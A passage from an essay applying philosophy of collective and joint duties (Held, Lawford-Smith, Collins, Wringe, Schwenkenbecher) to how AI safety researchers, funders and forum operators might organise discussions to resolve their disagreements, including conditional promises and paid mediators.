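Some of the ideal's critics are rationalists. In 2014 an intensive-care nurse who wrote on LessWrong questioned how well it suits someone who is one part of a large system. A hospital depends on people who do a limited job reliably and trust others to do theirs. If every nurse took charge of every outcome, they would exhaust themselves and get in each other's way. Researchers who try to carry a joint project alone run a similar risk. Arnold and Andreev both burned out after trying, and their projects did not benefit.

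The claim that the outcome is always your fault is also false if taken literally. Nadia can prepare well, listen carefully and admit her doubts, but she cannot make Oscar reconsider. If he doesn't, the failure may be his fault or nobody's. If Nadia believes it is always hers, she may keep pressing him after the conversation has stopped being useful, or feel guilty about something she could not have prevented.

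A sense of personal responsibility can do harm when people act on their own judgement in matters that affect everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people have each seen a colleague's private draft, and publishing it would be a mistake. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, there is a 65% chance that somebody will. A person who thinks publication would help the field should therefore ask why none of the other nine has published the draft, and should certainly consult its author.

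A milder reading of heroic responsibility avoids most of these problems. Under it, you are responsible for checking whether your step achieved anything and, if it did not, for considering the next one. Nadia may reasonably decide that she can't spare six months. She can still ask a funder to pay two other people to do the work, and if the funder does not answer, she can ask another.

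## Can a scattered community have a duty, and who must act on it?

Nadia may ask several funders to pay for the work and hear from each that it is somebody else's job. No single researcher or funder can settle the field's cruxes, so it seems that none of them has a duty to do so. The AI safety community as a whole might be able to settle them, but it has no committee, vote or leader through which to decide to try. Everyone could then agree that someone ought to do the work, even though no particular researcher or funder does wrong by leaving it undone.

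Philosophers have mostly discussed this puzzle using examples of rescue. In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles them. The other five do nothing, and the victim is dead after five minutes. Two or more bystanders acting together could almost certainly have stopped the attack without serious injury. Each can truthfully say that they could not have stopped it alone, but most of us would not accept that as an excuse.

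Held thought we may blame the five together, because any reasonable person could see what they should do. *How We Fail to Know* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021) quotes her rule for less obvious cases. If a reasonable person could not tell what the group should do, we may not blame its members for failing to do it, but we may sometimes blame them for not forming an organised group that could decide.

The right action is less obvious for disagreements about alignment, because nobody knows which sort of discussion would settle a crux, or whether any would. By Held's rule, we can't blame researchers for not having settled how hard alignment is, though we might blame them for never setting up a group that could decide what to try. Researchers also have a better excuse than the bystanders, because they have other important work to do and the bystanders had none during those five minutes.

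### Whether ten unorganised people can have a duty

The ten researchers from the earlier example can have a useful discussion only if all of them take part. In this version of the example, the discussion would resolve their dispute, each of them believes this, and nobody has yet written to anybody else.

Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, would say that the ten have no duty to hold the discussion, because you can only have a duty to do what you are able to do. Being able to do something means roughly that you would probably succeed if you tried, and ten people with no way of making a joint decision cannot try. In her view, a group can act, and so have duties, once somebody has set common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, somebody assigns the roles, and at least two people let the results influence their decisions. A company easily meets these conditions, but the ten researchers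 and "humanity" do not.

Unorganised people sometimes bring about a result together by chance. Lawford-Smith imagines a cattle farm that will go out of business if fewer than 60% of its regular customers order this month. Some customers happen to fall ill, others travel and others are given meat, so the farm closes. The closure was possible, since it happened, but we would not say that the customers had the ability to close the farm. Similarly, if the ten researchers all happened to get stuck at the same airport and resolved their dispute there, that would not show that they had been able to resolve it all along.

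Held's bystanders are a harder case for Lawford-Smith, because strangers who watch and respond to each other might reliably stop an attack. She suggests that such people may already count as an organised group. She is more confident that we can say everything we need to about what each bystander should have done without assigning a duty to the five as a group. She also notes that such spontaneous cooperation works only when the roles are obvious. Bystanders can see that somebody should grab the attacker's arms, but it is not obvious who should concede what in an argument about deceptive AI.

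Blomberg and Petersson (2020) question the claim that only a single agent can try. In their example, two people could save two children, but only by working together. It seems natural to tell the pair "You must save the two children!", and several people can arguably try something together without forming a single agent. Two neighbours lifting a sofa, for instance, are both trying to lift it, and they don't need a constitution to do so. The ten researchers are less like the neighbours, because they have not been in touch.

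In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe argues that a group may have a duty if it could become able to act, just as you can owe me money when your pockets are empty, provided that you can get to the bank. On his view, the ten have a duty even before any of them contacts the others. He accepts that a claim about duty must be addressed to somebody whose behaviour it could affect, but says this need not be whoever has the duty. If young children ought not to make a lot of noise in a theatre, for example, we address their parents, who must then do something about it. Likewise, we can address "the ten ought to hold this discussion" to each of the ten, and each then has a duty to do something that helps bring it about.

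Wringe argues in *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'* (2020) that one prominent argument against such duties relies on a version of "ought implies can" that does not suit things people do together. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins (2022) agrees that unorganised groups can have abilities but denies that large ones can have obligations, because attributing an ability to a group helps explain what happens, whereas an obligation has to guide action. Her conclusion is about groups as large as "humanity", so it leaves open whether ten researchers might have a duty that the whole field could not have.

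This disagreement matters more after a failure than before one. If nobody writes and the field wastes fifty researcher-years on a mistaken approach, Lawford-Smith can fault each of the ten only for not sending a message. She thinks we may regret the waste but not call it avoidable, since no agent had control over it. She concedes that this is unsatisfying but replies that this doesn't justify saying something false. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret if they could have formed a group that would have prevented the harm, even if no existing agent could have prevented it. His account better explains why the ten should feel worse than someone who forgot to answer an email. But Lawford-Smith says that her view and Wringe's call for much the same action, so the ten don't have to decide between them before writing to each other.

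### What each of the ten can do alone

Stephanie Collins proposed in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that individuals can have duties to take steps toward forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to do what only it can do. Lawford-Smith developed this idea and described some of the steps, such as telling others you are willing to cooperate if they are, persuading people who hesitate, and acting once enough people have agreed.

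The promise should be conditional on others taking part. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, you and two friends come across a stalled car that takes three people to move. Your friends dislike the driver and refuse to help, so you have no duty to push the car alone. Similarly, a researcher has no duty to set aside a week for a discussion that nobody else will attend.

Lawford-Smith also says that if a result needs everyone's contribution, a claim about what the group should do can be shorthand for a claim about what each member should do. In her example, a supermarket will stop using plastic bags only if no customer complains, so no customer should complain. The stalled car needs everyone too, but the difference seems to be that a customer who keeps quiet loses very little if somebody else complains, while a person who pushes the car alone wastes their effort. A week of discussion is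 more like pushing the car, because the time is wasted if nobody else takes part.

A conditional promise avoids most of that waste. In the earlier example, the discussion was worth 10 to each researcher if all ten came, working alone was worth 3, and doubts about their colleagues kept everybody away. Now let them promise by email to come if the other nine promise too. If there is again only a 1% chance that all nine others will, the promise is worth

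0.01 × (10 − 3) = 0.07

on average. If 3 is the value of a week's research, 0.07 is worth about an hour, and the email takes five minutes.

Lawford-Smith argues that a person can send the email even if nobody else will, and that sending it takes so little effort that people will seldom have a good excuse not to. She admits that willing people may still disagree about what the group is for or who should lead it. The first email should therefore propose a question, a date and a chair, so that anyone who objects to one of them can say so immediately.

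If the ten then let the chair decide how the discussion will run, they probably become what Collins calls a collective, a group with a decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of her book *Group Duties*, she distinguishes collectives from coalitions, whose members share a goal and are disposed to work together for it but have no such procedure, and from combinations, which are all other groups. She argues that only collectives can have duties of their own, though the members of coalitions and combinations may have duties to respond to each other with a view to the result. *Group duties without decision-making procedures* disputes that a group needs such a procedure to have a duty.

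AI safety researchers look like a coalition when the goal is avoiding catastrophe, but they may be only a combination when it comes to resolving their own disagreements, since many of them don't have that goal. In Collins's view, members of a coalition with such duties should start by asking what "we" should do, while members of a combination should each ask what "I" should do given what the others are likely to do. Ten people who reason as "we" would see that the discussion is best for all of them and turn up. But someone who reasons this way among colleagues who don't may be the only one to turn up, as in effect happened to Arnold when he expected others to hunt stag. Making a conditional promise is an easy way to find out which kind of group you are in.

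### What they know about each other

Schwenkenbecher thinks that people can hold a duty jointly without forming a new agent. In *The limits of joint duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2014) points out that unstructured groups have no established procedure for making decisions, but their members may still be able to act together. Whether they have a duty to do so depends largely on what they know. *The Epistemology of Group Duties* begins with a trail ride on which Schwenkenbecher's friend Jane fell badly, and the other two riders stopped and jumped off their horses. Schwenkenbecher suggests looking first at what people in such a situation know, and only then at which of Collins's three types their group belongs to. Schmid similarly thinks we may blame Held's strangers, even though they were not organised, if they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

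By this standard, the ten researchers have a joint duty once each knows that all ten are needed and what they would have to do. If they don't know whether the others are willing, or disagree about what would help, they may have an excuse.

But people also have a duty to find things out, including what others know. In Schwenkenbecher's variation on the pond example, it takes two passers-by to save the child. One of them can't excuse herself by saying she thought the other hadn't noticed, because she should have shouted. In another example, two friends plan to go to a concert and agree that whoever learns the time and place first will tell the other. One sends a message and the other reads it without replying. Both now know where to go, but the sender doesn't know that the other friend does, and may stay at home. A researcher makes the same mistake by reading an invitation, deciding to accept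 if others do, and telling no one.

Some evidence suggests that people stay quiet when they misjudge what others think. Schwenkenbecher cites a survey by Geiger and Swim (2016) of students who did not doubt climate change. These students were less willing to discuss it when they wrongly thought their fellow students disagreed, and those who were concerned became more willing after seeing accurate figures. Talking about climate change takes less effort than a week of argument about alignment, so correcting such beliefs might have less effect on the ten.

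Schwenkenbecher doesn't say how much effort these duties require. Time spent learning what a group could do together is time not spent on imperfect solutions that are already available, and she doubts that learning should always come first. This supports Rohin Shah and others who would rather get on with research. She also describes an especially disheartening situation in which everybody knows that nobody knows how to solve the problem. AI safety may be close to this, since long conversations have failed publicly. Another philosopher, Michael Doan, warns against using such uncertainty to justify doing nothing. A sensible compromise is that people who doubt the method can decline six months of discussion but should still spend an hour writing down their cruxes.

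### From ten people to a whole field

If a discussion needs all ten researchers, one refusal prevents it, and we know whom to ask about it. Schwenkenbecher calls this strict joint necessity. Most large problems involve wide joint necessity, in which the group needs many of its members but not all of them, as a choir can perform with a few singers missing. If any ten of 200 researchers could resolve the dispute, each can point to 199 others who could take part instead.

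True beliefs can also do damage in such groups. Measles stops spreading when about 93% to 95% of people are immune, so a few parents can refuse vaccination without undermining the protection. If many parents know this and each thinks hardly anyone else knows it, too many will refuse. A survey of 60 researchers that needs 50 replies could fail in the same way. Ten people can ignore it harmlessly, but perhaps 30 will assume they are among the ten. The organiser should publish a running count of replies.

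Wringe discusses an example closer to the field's position. One might think that in 1945 the German people had a duty to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for their crimes, although after the defeat no organised body existed that could do it. An individual German could not put anyone on trial, but could help build a state whose courts could. Similarly, a researcher who can't settle the field's cruxes may still have some duty to support a body that could try to settle them.

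The obvious objection is that this doesn't tell anyone what to do. Wringe replies that people are often unsure of their duties, which doesn't make those duties indefinite. He may be right, but his reply won't help a researcher choose between answering a survey and founding an institute. If the field has a duty, somebody still has to divide up the work.

### Who has the strongest reason to act

Someone may have a special reason to do a piece of this work because they can do it, it would require little sacrifice, it is their job, they benefit from it, or they caused the obstacle that makes it necessary. These reasons apply to different people.

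| Group | Main reason to ask them | What they could do | Their best excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | Nobody else can state or revise their views | Write down their cruxes and correct summaries | Their other work is valuable |
| Junior researchers | Their time costs the field less | Draft summaries and follow up on replies | They depend on the people they would be questioning |
| Funders | They can pay, and better information improves their grants | Hire organisers and protect applicants who disagree with them | Their involvement may distort what people say |
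| Forum operators | Running the discussion is already their job | Host conditional promises and show who has joined | They cannot make anyone take part |
| Commentators | They use other people's arguments in their own work | Ask each side to check their account of it | They cannot see private documents |
| Employers who forbid staff to speak | They caused the obstacle | Let staff answer agreed questions | Some information is secret or dangerous |

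The companies, foundations and teams that run forums in the table have procedures for making decisions, so they can have duties even on Lawford-Smith's view, and the puzzle about unorganised groups doesn't excuse them. Their staff may also have duties. Collins (2019) argues in *Beyond individualism* that when a group has a duty, its members acquire duties to help the group fulfil it. For example, a researcher whose employer forbids public statements could use the company's procedures to ask for a narrower rule.

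Conjecture found that such rules can stop people who want to talk. If several companies have them, each may say that relaxing its own would achieve little. In a similar example from Lawford-Smith, one hundred people drop litter into a small lake, one person per day, and eventually the fish die. She thinks each person is responsible for their own litter, although the hundred had no joint duty to protect the fish. Likewise, each company is responsible for its own rule whatever the others do.

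That responsibility is limited. A company that has silenced its staff should relax the rule where it can, but it doesn't also have to organise the field's discussions. It may have good reasons to keep some technical details private, though these seldom apply to a statement such as "I would be less worried if interpretability methods caught deception in a blind test".

People who explain their views badly also make disagreements harder to work on. After spending some time going through old discussion threads, Seth Herd wrote in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that MIRI's leaders had not done enough to condense their views for people who can't read a lot of diffuse text. It took him surprisingly long to see how much their pessimism depends on the premise that people and institutions will make mistakes even if alignment is fairly easy. He considered this the most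 underappreciated crux. If he is right, MIRI has a stronger reason to state that premise briefly than its readers have to spend weeks looking for it. MIRI could fairly answer that it has explained itself for years, and that readers who disagree often blame the explanation.

Forum operators can do their part with fairly little effort by hosting a page for conditional promises. Commentators should be careful when they write that "everyone in the field" believes something, because a researcher who disagrees may conclude that they are alone and keep quiet.

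### When the most able are the busiest

Senior researchers could usually write the best account of a dispute, but their other work is often the most valuable as well. Suppose a summary would take a senior researcher 10 days and a junior one 30, and a day of the senior's research is worth four of the junior's. The field loses the equivalent of 40 junior days if the senior writes the summary, but 34 if the junior writes it and the senior spends one day correcting it. The junior should write it, despite being three times slower.

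Some of this work can only be done by a particular person. A junior researcher can't revise Christiano's probabilities for him or promise on his behalf to accept a test. Senior researchers should keep these tasks and hand over the rest, which might reduce their part to a day or two per dispute. A researcher who says they are too busy even for that is making a much stronger claim than one who declines to write the summary.

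The people who would benefit most from resolving a disagreement may be unable to help resolve it. A newcomer choosing between two research agendas might save years if somebody settled the dispute between them, but probably doesn't yet understand it well enough to write about it. It would also be unfair to give junior researchers the work only because their time costs less. A student who tells a future employer that its research rests on a doubtful premise risks more than a professor with a permanent post. Funders could reduce that risk by paying students for such work and promising in advance to judge the work by its accuracy.

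The group that caused a problem may also be poorly placed to fix it. An AI company that has kept its staff silent is a poor choice to host the discussion, because researchers elsewhere may not trust it to choose the questions. It would do better to give its staff two days to attend and let someone else run the meeting.

### Paying mediators and specialists

The people who benefit from this work can pay those who have time to do it. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 already used paid or specialist help with parts of it, including LessWrong's test readers, CaML's polls and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

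The talks between the *AI 2027* group and the "normal technology" group came closest to mediation, because moderators helped and Nicholas Carlini drafted the joint essay. A funder could pay people to do this work, though they would need to know the subject well. Once they identified a crux, the funder could hire a specialist to investigate it, such as a security researcher to assess whether a copied AI system would be hard to shut down.

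Some people may already be willing to do this work. Herd offered to explain MIRI's thinking to other alignment researchers, while making clear that he did not speak for MIRI. A commenter challenged his view that AI systems could help with their own alignment. After the two had exchanged several long replies, the commenter realised they didn't know how much of a crux the claim was for Herd, and suggested a phone call. Herd answered that it was a pretty big one. A mediator might have asked that question at the start. Herd had also spent a lot of time on several unfinished posts, so with a few months' salary he might have produced a fuller account than the "super short, sloppy version" he published.

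A funder who pays for mediation removes only part of the burden. If a ten-person discussion takes 40 days to prepare and two days of each participant's time, a mediator can take over the preparation, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed $600 a day. The participants would still have to spend a total of 20 days on the discussion, even if the funder paid them too.

This also largely answers whether paying fulfils a duty or only passes it to someone else. A researcher who gives $5,000 toward a mediator's salary may have done their share of organising a discussion, but they still owe the mediator honest answers about their own cruxes. Organising is like military service in the American Civil War, when a man drafted into the Union army could hire a substitute and the army still got a soldier. Stating your own cruxes is like giving evidence in court, where a witness can't send a substitute because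 the court needs what that witness knows.

A mediator who accepts a salary to find out why two schools disagree has a more definite duty than anyone had before, and can't excuse inaction by saying that 199 other people could have done the work. The funder keeps a smaller duty to choose a competent person, check their work and replace them if they do it badly. It should also let both schools approve the choice, particularly if it funds one of them, because a side that distrusts the mediator will give guarded answers.

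Hiring a mediator could lead researchers who used to answer critics to leave that job to the mediator. The mediator's contract could guard against this by requiring the mediator to publish a list of the people they asked and the questions each one answered. The list should distinguish those who declined from those whose employers did not let them reply.
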